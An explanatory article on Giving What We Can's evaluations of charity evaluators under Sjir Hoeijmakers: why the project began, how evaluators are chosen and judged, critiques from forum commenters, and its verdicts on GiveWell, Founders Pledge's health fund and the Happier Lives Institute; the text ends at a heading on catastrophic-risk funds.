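# Sjir Hoeijmakers and Giving What We Can's evaluations of charity evaluators: reasons, method and reception

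## Why did Giving What We Can start evaluating charity evaluators?

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a non-profit that encourages people to give a substantial share of their income to charity, and to choose charities by how much good the money does. It began in 2009 and is best known for its 10% Pledge, a promise to give a tenth of one's income, from that day until retirement, to the charities one believes do the most good. Pledgers don't have to give through GWWC. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers, told the animal-advocacy podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp that GWWC exists to support pledgers, not to police them (*Sjir Hoeijmakers on a small commitment that will help millions of animals*). GWWC's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 10,000 people had taken the pledge, and the organisation's wider community of pledgers and donors had given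 more than $500 million.

The pledge doesn't specify where the money should go, so GWWC also publishes recommendations. Julian Hazell, who worked on content and research at GWWC, told the University of Oxford (2022) that many members "place strong trust" in them. Hoeijmakers became responsible for justifying that trust. He joined as Director of Research in August 2022, according to GWWC's staff profile, *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, after working as a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. When the chief executive Luke Freeman stepped down in 2024, Hoeijmakers became interim chief executive in September, and GWWC's boards made the appointment permanent in November (Giving What We Can, 2024). He was therefore building the project when he wrote about it in 2022 and 2023, and was head of the organisation that runs it when he spoke about it in 2025 and 2026.

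### Evaluators, fundraisers and donors

In *Overview of effective giving organisations*, Hoeijmakers (2023) divided the organisations in GWWC's field by what they do. Evaluators identify good opportunities for giving, with methods inspired by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Fundraisers collect money for opportunities that others have identified. Some organisations do both. GWWC also counts grantmaking funds as evaluators, because fund managers decide which projects receive donors' money.

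Ayuda Efectiva promotes effective giving in Spain. Its Global Health Fund passes donations on to a selection of the charities that GiveWell recommends, according to a directory called *List of EA related organisations*. GiveWell is an evaluator that looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives, mostly in poor countries. Donors to the fund therefore rely on GiveWell's research as well as Ayuda Efectiva's selection. If GiveWell has overrated a charity in the fund, the mistake affects where their money goes unless someone re-examines the charity, which a fundraiser without researchers can't easily do.

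### What GWWC did before 2023

GWWC had stopped researching charities itself more than five years before Hoeijmakers arrived, so by then it was already in much the same position as Ayuda Efectiva. It began researching evaluators in 2023, which people sometimes mistakenly describe as a switch from researching charities.

In 2016 GWWC was one of several projects inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford-based organisation. *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2016) announced that GWWC would drop its own list of global health and development charities and recommend GiveWell's instead. GWWC's list already drew largely on GiveWell's research, and having two such similar lists had caused confusion. William MacAskill, who was taking over as head of the centre, also thought the team could do more good with other research. What remained of GWWC's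 research team became an advisory service for major donors. *CEA update, February 2017* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) announced the service's closure. It had moved less money than the centre expected, and its research had not added enough to the work of GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of its researchers moved to GiveWell and another to Founders Pledge, two of the evaluators GWWC would later rely on.

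The University of Oxford reported that by March 2022 GWWC was using Founders Pledge and Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities that help animals, in addition to GiveWell. GWWC has since explained on its page about the project that it chose them based on their public reputation in the field and whether their stated approach seemed broadly to suit its donors. Hoeijmakers said in the 2025 interview that the recommendations had rested purely on reputation and trust.

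GWWC has also defended those earlier choices. In its FAQ answer *Why did you decide to more deeply investigate the third-party evaluators*, it wrote that it had chosen the evaluators "for good reason", because they shared its belief that a good charity makes a real difference, does so at low cost, and has evidence or careful reasoning behind it. This is compatible with Hoeijmakers's blunter account. An evaluator can hold these beliefs and still estimate costs badly or recommend a charity that has no good use for more money, and nobody independent had checked the evaluators' work until 2023.

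### The argument of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, *Evaluating the evaluators* (Hoeijmakers and Townsend, 2022) announced the project on the EA Forum, where the effective altruism community discusses its work. Hoeijmakers and Michael Townsend were then the only members of GWWC's research team.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) began its argument by pointing out that the field had grown to over 40 organisations and projects, more than 25 of which only raised funds and had no research capacity. Such fundraisers have to take their recommendations from evaluators, and most of them used the same three as GWWC: GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge.

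Hoeijmakers and Townsend thought that fundraisers and individual donors had very little information to help them choose evaluators. The choice seemed to depend on reputation, personal impressions and trust. Some fundraisers and donors may not have known of the alternatives, or may have kept an arrangement only because it already existed. Many fundraisers also dealt separately with each evaluator they used and each charity they recommended, which made extra work for everybody.

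From this they concluded that fundraisers needed a quality check on evaluators, new and existing, and a single, accessible overview of all the recommendations from evaluators whose methods passed. They argued that both needs were becoming more pressing because the numbers of evaluators and fundraisers were rising. From 2023, GWWC would therefore assess evaluators' methodology, share its findings, and promote the recommendations of those that met a certain standard. It would consider any evaluator that could be seen to maximise impact under some reasonably common worldview, meaning a donor's values and starting assumptions, such as how much animals count. Hoeijmakers and Townsend conceded that they could never be perfectly neutral about this.

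There was little evidence of demand. Giving What We Can had checked with "a subset of fundraising organisations" but gave no figures. A commenter from the Swedish fundraiser Ge Effektivt wrote under the post that donors or others had sometimes asked it about the matter. Giving What We Can argued in the post that fundraisers had no good way of telling whether the three popular evaluators were a bad choice, but gave no evidence that they were.

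Hoeijmakers's own directory, published two months later, supports that modest claim. It listed over 50 organisations, and he warned that a listing meant only that an organisation associated itself with effective giving, and that nobody had vetted its research. In the comments, a researcher from CEARCH, a young evaluator, volunteered it for inclusion. Hoeijmakers asked whether it planned to publish recommendations that year and added it when he heard that it probably would. That is a sensible way to run a directory, but a fundraiser could use the list only to find evaluators, not to decide which ones to rely on.

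### Reasons that came later

The 2022 announcement justified the project mainly by other organisations' needs. Three years later, Hoeijmakers told the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp that GWWC's own need had come first. As research director, he had to justify its recommendations and did not feel able to. More and more organisations could call themselves impact-focused evaluators and produce some nice statistics. He also knew people at several of them and feared being biased. He said he learned that smaller organisations in other countries had the same problem only while exploring the idea. An interview is weaker evidence of motives than a text from the time, but the two accounts don't conflict, because GWWC was itself one of the organisations with little information to rely on.

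GWWC also cites limited capacity on its page about the project. The United States alone has more than a million charities, far too many for one research team. This is a weak reason by itself, because GiveWell can't cover a million charities either. But the same page also says that over a dozen impact-focused evaluators now exist and that some recommend different charities within the same cause area (a group of related problems, such as animal welfare), which makes the argument stronger. A small team that examines how an evaluator works learns something about every recommendation that evaluator makes. If the team studied charities directly, it would get through only a handful, and in global health it would again be repeating GiveWell's work, which is why the Centre for Effective Altruism stopped doing such research in 2016. GWWC has kept to this position, and its 2026 strategy lists doing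 its own charity evaluations among the things it will not take up that year.

The other reasons GWWC added later are that it hopes to give the evaluators independent feedback and to improve their incentives. In Giving What We Can's *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session held on the EA Forum that November, Townsend said that better incentives had been a good part of the motivation. While fundraisers choose evaluators by reputation, an evaluator may gain nothing by improving its methods, since few outsiders will notice. Once someone publishes a judgement of those methods and donations follow it, careful work is rewarded. The 2022 announcement does not mention either benefit, but by 2025 Hoeijmakers called the effect on evaluators one of the things that had most pleasantly surprised him.

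### Who evaluates the evaluator of evaluators?

The day after the announcement, a commenter, Hendrik Broering, welcomed the plan but raised the worry that an evaluator of evaluators might need its own evaluator, and so on without end. Broering added that in practice the public will have to trust someone at some point. The host of How I Learned to Love Shrimp had a similar reaction. He told Hoeijmakers in 2025 that when he first heard of the project, he wondered whether it was an April Fool's joke.

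Hoeijmakers replied to Broering on 6 December 2022 that what matters is how much value each additional layer provides. He argued that the objection applies just as well to the first layer, since charities already report on their own impact without GiveWell. In his view, GiveWell is worth having because there are very many charities and donors, and little independent information on how the charities compare. He thought the same had become true of evaluators and fundraisers, now that there were so many of them. He did not think a third layer would be worth having, since at most one organisation was active in the second.

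This answers the regress. Each layer of evaluation is mainly useful for comparing the things beneath it, and the layers shrink quickly, from a million charities to a dozen or so evaluators to a single organisation checking them. So an evaluator of GWWC's evaluations would have had nothing to compare them with.

Broering's remark about trust is harder to dismiss. No one checks the last layer of evaluation, which here consisted of two people. They were open about how much depended on their judgement. In the 2023 session, the commenter Vasco Grilo pressed the team on how it decides which worldviews are plausible enough to serve. Townsend replied that the research team made a subjective judgement, informed by other organisations' work on comparing causes, and had no strong justification for it. Moreover, Hoeijmakers had come from Founders Pledge, one of the three evaluators that most fundraisers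 used.

Published reasoning and competition can each help make up for a missing layer, and Hoeijmakers has appealed to both. GWWC publishes its reasoning so that people who doubt a verdict can read the report and dispute it, which is far easier than founding another organisation. On competition, he wrote in the same reply to Broering that the second layer should not be "fully or forever centralised in GWWC". He saw value, up to a point, in more fundraisers having some research capacity of their own, and he did not expect them to do whatever GWWC said. If several organisations assessed evaluators, their verdicts might differ and donors would have to choose again, but between a few public reports rather than among dozens of charities' claims about themselves.

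GWWC has so far had little competition in evaluating evaluators. In *GWWC's effective giving ecosystem strategy 2026-27*, Hoeijmakers and Moore (2026) were still inviting other organisations to "collaborate and compete" on this work, because the gap was larger than GWWC could fill alone. Hoeijmakers's reply justified adding a layer of evaluation, but it only partly addressed the question of trust. The rest of the answer still depends on another organisation accepting that invitation.

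### The position in 2026

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counted more than 70 organisations in the field as of May 2026, compared with "over 40" in the original announcement. Part of the rise may come from fuller counting, since Hoeijmakers's directory already listed more than 50 two months after the announcement. Funding also grew, from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly three quarters of the 2025 total came through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which both have large research staffs. The national fundraising organisations, for which a quality check matters most, raised about $64 million, or about 3% of the total. There are still few evaluators, and only nine organisations have three or more people working on evaluation or grantmaking.

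After a summit of effective giving organisations in 2026, GWWC considered expanding its services to the field and also considered dropping them. It kept three: convening meetings, collecting information about the field, and what it calls quality control, which covers the evaluation of evaluators and a set of tools for measuring impact. Hoeijmakers and Lucas Moore, who manages GWWC's partnerships, explained that GWWC needs the evaluations for its own recommendations anyway, so sharing them takes few extra resources. They also listed circumstances in which GWWC might hand some of this work to a separate body. One is a serious conflict of interest, for instance if GWWC had to evaluate one of its own funders. This could plausibly happen, since Moore's memo names Coefficient Giving as both one of the nine larger evaluators and the biggest single funder of charities that, like GWWC, support other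 charities.

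## How does it choose which evaluators to assess, and how does it judge them?

In 2023 there were far more evaluators than GWWC's two researchers could assess, so it began with three cause areas: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks (disasters that could do harm worldwide). GWWC says on its project page that it relied on other organisations' research comparing causes, including Open Philanthropy's. It thinks these areas contain some of the most cost-effective opportunities under a broad range of worldviews. It has not yet covered climate change or organisations that promote effective giving, though it considers both promising.

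### Choosing the evaluators

In 2023 the team decided to assess two evaluators in each area, which was enough for a comparison and left more time for each. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the 16 effective giving organisations it surveyed, mostly larger national fundraisers, also preferred a few careful evaluations to many quick ones. GWWC ran the survey mainly to find out which evaluations would help them most. It also looked at where its own donors gave, and favoured evaluators from its earlier list of trusted ones.

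In global health it chose GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing. In animal welfare it chose Animal Charity Evaluators and the Animal Welfare Fund. For catastrophic risks it chose the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. The Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund belong to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds.

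The team left out Founders Pledge, even though it was popular with fundraisers and had its own catastrophic-risk fund. In Giving What We Can's question-and-answer session of November 2023, a commenter, Siao Si, asked why the team had picked the other two funds instead. Hoeijmakers gave two main reasons. GWWC's donors had so far given most to the Long-Term Future Fund, so more was at stake there. Longview was also one of the evaluators that other organisations most often said they didn't yet rely on but wanted to know more about. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) reports that six of the 16 surveyed organisations named Longview, second only to the Happier Lives Institute.

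These are good reasons for deciding which evaluators would be most useful to assess, but they don't help much in judging which fund is best. Being left out also mattered because, after the 2023 round, GWWC recommended almost nothing that didn't come from an evaluator it had assessed and accepted. It therefore dropped several charities it had previously recommended on trust. It hoped to assess Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund in 2024, but had not done so by the end of the 2025 round.

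The criteria for choosing evaluators changed in 2024. Those in Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* still include where donors give, but no longer mention the survey, the old list of trusted evaluators or the rule of two per area. The team also considered how impact-focused it expected an evaluator to be, and how likely the team itself was to reach a justifiable conclusion in the time available.

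That last criterion keeps the team from starting evaluations it can't finish. In 2023 the team had abandoned its evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute because finishing no longer seemed worthwhile. But the criterion also favours evaluators whose work is easy to check. Catastrophic-risk funds are hard to check because, as Townsend noted, experts often disagree about whether a grant is good. GWWC assessed none of these funds in 2024 or 2025, although it has not given this difficulty as the reason.

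### From general questions to a decision

GWWC follows three principles in its evaluations: usefulness, transparency and justifiability. Usefulness means the team investigates what could change its decision and stops once it can decide. Transparency means it publishes its reasoning, as far as confidentiality allows. A decision is justifiable if the team can defend it openly from the evidence it has seen. GWWC puts these principles ahead of covering everything or treating every evaluator identically. It also keeps evaluators informed of its thinking throughout, partly to help them improve.

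The process has four steps. The team first uses a general list of questions to request information. Townsend published the 2023 list, which asks, for example, whose interests an evaluator counts, how often it rejects a charity it has seriously begun to investigate, and whether it has fundraising interests that could influence its research. The team never expected to answer every question.

Next, GWWC defines the cruxes, the questions whose answers would decide whether it relies on the evaluator. For the Animal Welfare Fund, one crux was whether its "review and grading processes look like they are tracking marginal cost-effectiveness". If they didn't, GWWC would have had little reason to trust the fund's future grants, even if some past ones had been excellent.

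In the third step, the team sends the cruxes to the evaluator for comment and sometimes changes them in response. Finally, the team investigates the cruxes, asking more questions and sharing provisional views, until it can justify a decision. At Longview, for instance, Townsend read the internal reasoning behind several grants. For one older grant, he compared Longview's forecasts with what the recipient had achieved, and found the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected.

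Outside experts played a larger part from 2024. Whitfield (2024), in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, explained that they now commented twice, first on the proposed cruxes and then on the preliminary conclusions. Aidan Whitfield, a researcher at GWWC, was assessing Movement Grants, a programme through which Animal Charity Evaluators funds smaller and newer projects. The report has six cruxes, including how the programme sets the size of its grants and whether it gives enough weight to how many animals a project could help.

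### Why there is no scorecard

GWWC has no common score for evaluators because the cruxes differ from one to the next. Evaluators also measure different things. GiveWell weighs health against income using its own set of values, the Happier Lives Institute estimates changes in wellbeing, and others rely on subjective scores. Longview ranks the options it has at the time and funds the best, rather than requiring each grant to clear a fixed bar. It would have lost points on a scorecard that required a clear bar, but Townsend raised this with Longview and was persuaded that its approach might be right for a funder that makes relatively few grants.

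The reports are hard to compare, especially when they come from different years. In 2024 Whitfield compared Movement Grants with GWWC's 2023 findings on the Animal Welfare Fund, and listed the lack of a side-by-side evaluation among the report's limitations. After the 2025 round, Vasco Grilo asked whether GWWC had considered assessing all the evaluators in one cause area in the same year before moving to another. Whitfield replied that this was close to the team's ideal because it would make the standards more consistent, but that limited capacity and the difficulty of getting evaluators to take part at the same time had prevented it. The team still tries to run at least two evaluations in an area at the same time, but can't always do so.

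### The standard

GWWC wants to know an evaluator's marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar would do. This can differ greatly from the average. Suppose a charity has spent $1 million and helped 100,000 animals, or one for every $10. If its best projects are now fully funded and the remaining ones cost $50 per animal, the next dollar will do only a fifth as much good as the average dollar did in the past.

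Longview's fund often supports projects that another funder would otherwise have paid for, so part of a donation's effect is to free up that funder's money. Townsend therefore also examined Longview's grantmaking outside the fund and how well it coordinated with other funders.

At first the team asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities under some plausible worldview. External reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that bar if it was taken literally. Townsend explained that the team had meant only that there was no clearly better alternative among the options it had evaluated. By 2024 Whitfield had set out two versions of the bar. If GWWC already relies on an evaluator in the same cause area, it compares the candidate with that one. If not, the candidate's recommendations must plausibly be among the best options easily available to donors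 with the relevant worldview.

An evaluator's chances therefore depend on its competition. In global health that is GiveWell, and Matt Lerner, research director at Founders Pledge, doubted that anyone else could pass. In a comment on *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, by Giving What We Can, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), he argued that GWWC was using not only GiveWell's results but also its practices and level of certainty as the benchmark. Whitfield replied that rougher calculations would be enough if they showed, under cautious assumptions, that grants met the fund's own bar. The Happier Lives Institute, which GWWC also compared with GiveWell, called the comparison "a high hurdle to pass" in its reply to Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025).

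Conversely, Townsend said in the 2023 session that if a cause area had only one evaluator, GWWC might follow its recommendations without being particularly impressed by its work. A recommendation in one area can therefore rest on much weaker evidence than one in another. Huw, an EA Forum commenter, had assumed, partly from GWWC's messaging, that the Long-Term Future Fund was at least comparable to GiveWell. Townsend, who had left GWWC by then, replied that a donor very worried about AI might reasonably prefer that fund even if its evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. That is a fair defence of recommending the fund, but it doesn't help donors who can't tell from a list of recommendations how much the evidence varies.

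### Looking for the best option

In the 2023 session, a commenter, Jason, pointed out that evaluators have different goals. Some look for the single best use of a donation, while others, such as The Life You Can Save, offer a wider range of very good charities without implying that each might be the best. Jason didn't object to GWWC focusing on evaluators that seek the best, but worried that people would draw conclusions from a major organisation's absence from its list.

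Townsend agreed that GWWC was looking for the best recommendations, but said it could still examine an organisation with a long list and adopt only the entries that met its higher standard. GWWC had not looked at The Life You Can Save in 2023, so donors could not infer anything about that organisation's quality from its absence.

A decision not to rely on an evaluator doesn't necessarily mean that GWWC thinks the evaluator's recommendations are worse than others. When GWWC declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations in 2023, a reader asked why it still considered them worth a donor's attention. In a comment on the posted results, Hoeijmakers replied that the team had found that Animal Charity Evaluators put too little emphasis on marginal cost-effectiveness when choosing charities. The team had not compared those charities with GWWC's own recommendations, so it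 couldn't say that they were worse. In its 2024 decision on Founders Pledge's global health fund, GWWC similarly couldn't justify calling the fund competitive with GiveWell, but thought that it might be.

The burden of proof is therefore on the evaluator. This protects donors from recommendations that nobody can defend, but it sometimes excludes an excellent option because the evidence for it is thin or private.

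A successor fund doesn't automatically inherit approval either. When EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, GWWC did not carry over the old fund's 2023 approval, because the new fund had different managers and a somewhat different remit. GWWC expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are enough grants to review, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page.

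### Different worldviews, and Grilo's challenge

GWWC compares evaluators within a cause area and leaves donors to choose between areas. Townsend likened this to Open Philanthropy's "worldview diversification", which means supporting the best options under several plausible worldviews instead of only one. A donor might choose global health, for example, because they put people before animals, distrust highly theoretical arguments about impact, or think saving a life is especially valuable. GWWC then tries to find the best option for that donor. It gives priority to worldviews that are focused on outcomes, somewhat impartial, and based on evidence and reason.

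Grilo questioned this approach in the 2023 session, asking whether GWWC was confident that the Animal Welfare Fund was less than ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's Top Charities Fund. Grilo also asked whether GWWC would keep recommending GiveWell's fund if it came to believe that the animal fund was more than ten times as cost-effective. Another question concerned the meat-eater problem. Saving people's lives or raising their incomes will probably increase the consumption of animal products, and the harm to farmed animals might outweigh the benefit to people.

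Townsend said the team was not confident about the factor of ten, which depends on how much one values animals compared with people. It would keep recommending GiveWell's fund as long as the fund was the best known option under at least one sufficiently plausible worldview. The team had not considered effects on animals in its evaluation of GiveWell, although a commenter had raised the same omission a year earlier under Hoeijmakers and Townsend's announcement. Townsend thought the team might look at these effects next time.

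Everything then depended on the team's subjective judgement of which worldviews are plausible enough. Townsend conceded that Grilo was "pushing on the right place" and that his own answer wasn't particularly satisfying. He was also reluctant to let two people's opinions settle such a contested question. He would probably have given all his own donations that year to GWWC's catastrophic-risk fund, but he knew others would disagree.

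The approach works for donors with firm views. Someone who gives animals no moral weight can ignore both of Grilo's questions, and someone who gives them a lot of weight can choose the animal fund. It works less well for a donor who cares about both people and animals and is considering a health charity, because GWWC can't tell them whether the effects on animals cancel out the benefits to people.

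GWWC also can't avoid comparing causes altogether. Grilo asked what GWWC would tell a donor who wanted it to decide how to give $1 million. Townsend said it would probably suggest dividing the money equally among its three cause area funds, which distribute donations according to its evaluations. He acknowledged that this wasn't the best possible division and that the team hadn't prioritized finding a better one. If donors take this advice, GWWC is deciding how much each cause receives, though it hasn't done much research on the proportions.

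Grilo also worried that pledgers' past giving could make the team hesitate to favour animals even if the evidence pointed that way. By his calculation, GWWC's pledgers had given about nine times as much to improving human lives as to animal welfare between 2020 and 2022. Townsend agreed that the team should guard against this, and said that GWWC would be willing to reach difficult conclusions about causes if it could justify them.

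### Limits the team admits

Time was the most obvious constraint. In both 2023 and 2024, the team spent about ten researcher-days on each evaluator, much of it on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. That is very little time to check an organisation like GiveWell, which had about 39 researchers, according to a figure Animal Charity Evaluators gave Giving What We Can and colleagues in 2024. The team therefore focused on the questions that mattered most to its conclusions and said where it remained uncertain.

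By 2025 the average had risen to about 20 days, according to Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, and again only a limited part of that was direct evaluation. The total time was still lower than in the first round because the number of evaluations fell from six in 2023 to three in 2024 and two in 2025. In 2024 Grilo offered to help fund the research if a share of any extra money, perhaps a third, went towards assessing animal welfare evaluators. Whitfield replied that GWWC probably wouldn't raise funds specifically for the project in the near future.

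Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid in such a small field. GWWC had initiated Longview's fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage the grants and written the fund's public reports. GWWC and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Partway through the evaluation GWWC handed the fund over to Longview completely, and Townsend disclosed the history at the start of the report. He also criticised GWWC's public reports for leaving out the arguments against grants that Longview had considered internally. Two of the three outside reviewers worked at Founders Pledge, which ran the rival fund that GWWC had not assessed.

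Many evaluators had never prepared for outside scrutiny, and the team couldn't always see what it needed. Longview shared only some of the reasoning behind its grants, and removed sensitive details from part of that. Townsend also studied Longview's internal procedures and described two grants without identifying them. He accepted that readers would still have to trust his judgement to a significant extent.

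The researchers also lacked deep knowledge of the fields they were assessing. In 2023 they asked outsiders to review drafts, but Townsend wrote that he would have liked expert advice earlier. The team addressed this in 2024 with two rounds of expert comment. It also tries to keep to how an evaluator works, which takes less specialist knowledge to assess than the merits of a particular grant.

Even with more time and expertise, GWWC would have gaps in its coverage, because some promising causes have no evaluator and no evaluator can examine every charity in its field. GWWC says it is highly confident that its recommendations come from the best research it has evaluated, but not that the options it leaves out do less good. It therefore lists many other programmes on its donation platform and gives donors material for investigating them.

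## What did it conclude about funds for global health and catastrophic risk?

GWWC has assessed three evaluators in global health and relies on only one of them, GiveWell. In 2023 it also assessed two catastrophic risk funds and accepted both, although it was less sure about them. Both funds closed in 2026, and GWWC is still looking for replacements.

### Why GWWC kept relying on GiveWell

In 2023 the team checked GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses and was impressed. Giving What We Can reported that the work never seemed exaggerated and that the reasoning generally had only minor faults, though GiveWell could have presented and explained it better.

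The team also noticed how much of the work depends on subjective judgement. For example, GiveWell has to decide how much saving a child's life is worth compared with raising a family's income, which no trial can settle. Its case for deworming (giving children pills against parasitic worms) also depends on uncertain estimates of how much the treatment raises their incomes as adults.

The Happier Lives Institute had already challenged those estimates in July 2022 with a critique of GiveWell's deworming model. When it tried to replicate the results, it found an error in the long-term effects on income. GiveWell replied that allowing these effects to fade over time would reduce the cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 10% to 30%. With that adjustment, it would have directed $2 million to $8 million less to deworming since late 2019, out of a total of $55 million.

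GWWC accepted that reasonable people could disagree with some of GiveWell's choices, but thought GiveWell had justified them well enough. The deworming episode gives this view some support, because GiveWell had published enough for a much smaller organisation to find the mistake, and GiveWell then estimated how much money the mistake had affected.

In 2025 the team wanted to know whether GiveWell had kept up its standards and whether the first evaluation had missed anything important. It checked one of GiveWell's top charities, Helen Keller Intl, and two examples of GiveWell's marginal grantmaking. Helen Keller Intl helps governments give young children vitamin A twice a year to reduce deaths. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* recommended $23.6 million for the programme, mostly to continue it in seven countries. The marginal examples were a $4.8 million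 grant to Taimaka for its malnutrition treatment programme in Nigeria and grants for what GiveWell calls Technical Support Units.

Giving What We Can found that GiveWell had validated its inputs carefully and made good use of outside experts. GiveWell had also made progress on all three weaknesses from 2023: how clearly it explained its work, how it reviewed its forecasts and how it handled uncertainty. Giving What We Can still wanted better justification for the subjective inputs.

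These checks show that GiveWell handles evidence well, but they don't make the evidence stronger. In a later review of vitamin A supplementation, GiveWell (2026) concluded that years of research had largely supported the case for the programme, but it was also funding more research on the remaining uncertainties and exploring whether a new randomised trial was feasible.

### The Founders Pledge fund

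The Founders Pledge Global Health and Development Fund aims to make grants that do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. In 2024 Giving What We Can decided not to recommend the fund because it couldn't confirm that the grants met this bar. Founders Pledge estimates the value of a grant with a back-of-the-envelope calculation (BOTEC). In some of these, Giving What We Can found errors and poorly justified subjective inputs, which meant those grants might fall below the bar.

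A small mistake can be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund is considering a $200,000 grant to a charity that would offer a treatment to 40,000 people. The fund expects 60% of them to complete it, and each person who does gains one unit of benefit. Cash transfers produce one unit for every $100.

- Benefit from the grant: 40,000 × 0.60 = 24,000 units
- Benefit from the same money given as cash: $200,000 ÷ $100 = 2,000 units
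- Ratio: 24,000 ÷ 2,000 = 12 times cash

The grant passes, but the 60% completion rate is a guess. If only 45% of people complete the treatment, the benefit falls to 18,000 units and the ratio to 9. The grant fails if the completion rate is below 50%. A grant estimated at 12 times cash would therefore still pass if any one of the multiplied inputs were up to about a sixth lower than estimated, and a grant estimated at 30 times cash would still pass if one were up to two thirds lower.

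The true completion rate might also be 75%, which would raise the ratio to 15. GWWC therefore did not rule out that the fund was as good as GiveWell.

The other problem was that the senior researcher who managed the fund had recently left, and Founders Pledge didn't have enough peer review, such as having colleagues look for flaws in a draft analysis, to reassure GWWC that the quality of its work would hold up. GWWC did credit Founders Pledge with supporting several organisations before GiveWell did. It also thought that Founders Pledge's willingness to back young organisations may have benefits that its estimates don't capture.

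GiveWell's analyses contain debatable inputs too, but GWWC judged it differently, partly because it found only minor faults in GiveWell's reasoning, whereas those at Founders Pledge could change whether a grant deserved funding. GiveWell also faced an easier test. GWWC already relied on it, so GiveWell mainly had to show that it hadn't got worse.

### The close decision on the Happier Lives Institute

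The Happier Lives Institute measures charities in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. In 2022 the institute argued that StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy, was more cost-effective than the alternatives in almost all cases. It estimated that StrongMinds did about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly.

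According to Giving What We Can's *Happier Lives Institute*, the institute had evaluated only cash transfers, group therapy, deworming and bednets when GWWC abandoned its first evaluation of it in 2023.

The team completed an evaluation in 2025 and decided not to rely on the institute yet. It called the decision unusually difficult and said reasonable people could disagree with it. The team asked whether the institute reliably finds charities at least as good as GiveWell's for donors who care much more about improving lives than about saving them. Such donors give little weight to the deaths that bednets prevent, so they should find bednets much less attractive than therapy.

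GWWC tested this with the Against Malaria Foundation, a GiveWell top charity that distributes bednets. The Happier Lives Institute had modelled the foundation in 2022, but used different assumptions when it evaluated Taimaka, the malnutrition charity, in 2024. When GWWC put the newer assumptions into the older model, the estimated benefit of bednets to people's quality of life rose substantially. The foundation's estimated overall cost-effectiveness was then comparable to that of the institute's top charities, though GWWC stressed that the estimate was highly uncertain. For comparison, the institute's *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) put those two therapy charities at 40 and 49 WELLBYs per $1,000.

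This was a good test because it used only the institute's own assumptions. GWWC only had to show that the institute's answer depended on which of its evaluations the assumptions came from, not argue that the institute undervalued saving lives, which would have been a dispute about ethics.

Friendship Bench had low attendance, and its own monitoring suggested much smaller effects than the institute had taken from the wider research on therapy. The team also wasn't convinced that the institute gave this evidence enough weight, and wanted clearer criteria for recommending a charity.

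The Happier Lives Institute thanked the team for a careful evaluation and accepted much of it. It agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent and promised to revisit the bednet model. It also planned to develop a structured way of rating how well charities carry out their programmes, to publish its code and spreadsheets, and to state a clearer bar for recommendations. The institute pointed out that GiveWell had around 50 researchers to its three or so, and that its budget was about 5% of GiveWell's.

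The institute did not accept that bednets greatly improve the lives of people who would have survived anyway. The main argument that they do is that a child who has less malaria may earn more as an adult, and that higher income may make that adult happier. The institute gave three reasons for caution.

- **Old and distant evidence.** Nobody has published direct evidence on how malaria in early childhood affects later wellbeing. Both GiveWell and the institute rely on two studies of campaigns that sprayed the insecticide DDT in the United States and India in the mid-20th century. They suggest that each year of malaria avoided raises income by roughly 2%, before adjustments.
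- **Small gains over a long time.** The best evidence on income and happiness comes from cash transfers, which raise incomes by 10% to 100% over a relatively short period. A simple conversion would treat a 1% rise for 40 years as equal to a 40% rise for one year, since 1 × 40 = 40 × 1. The institute doubts that people experience the two in the same way.
- **Deworming.** When the institute studied deworming, it found that small long-run gains in income did not lead to any detectable long-run gain in wellbeing.

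These are reasonable doubts, but the second could also support the opposite conclusion. One reader replied under Giving What We Can's announcement of the results that a small rise lasting 40 years might well do more for wellbeing than a large one lasting a year. The reader had little confidence in this and doubted that anyone could find out, because most studies are too small to detect a yearly rise of less than about 5%.

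The inconsistency also doesn't show which set of assumptions is wrong. The institute might resolve it by raising its estimate for bednets or lowering its estimate for Taimaka. GWWC's conclusion holds either way, because it concerned the reliability of the institute's process, not the quality of particular charities. GWWC said the institute's charities might still be better than GiveWell's by the institute's standards.

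As a result, GWWC's Global Health and Wellbeing Fund continued to give all its money to GiveWell's All Grants Fund. Donors who care mainly about improving lives can still consider the institute's charities, but GWWC doesn't recommend them.

### Two catastrophic-risk funds

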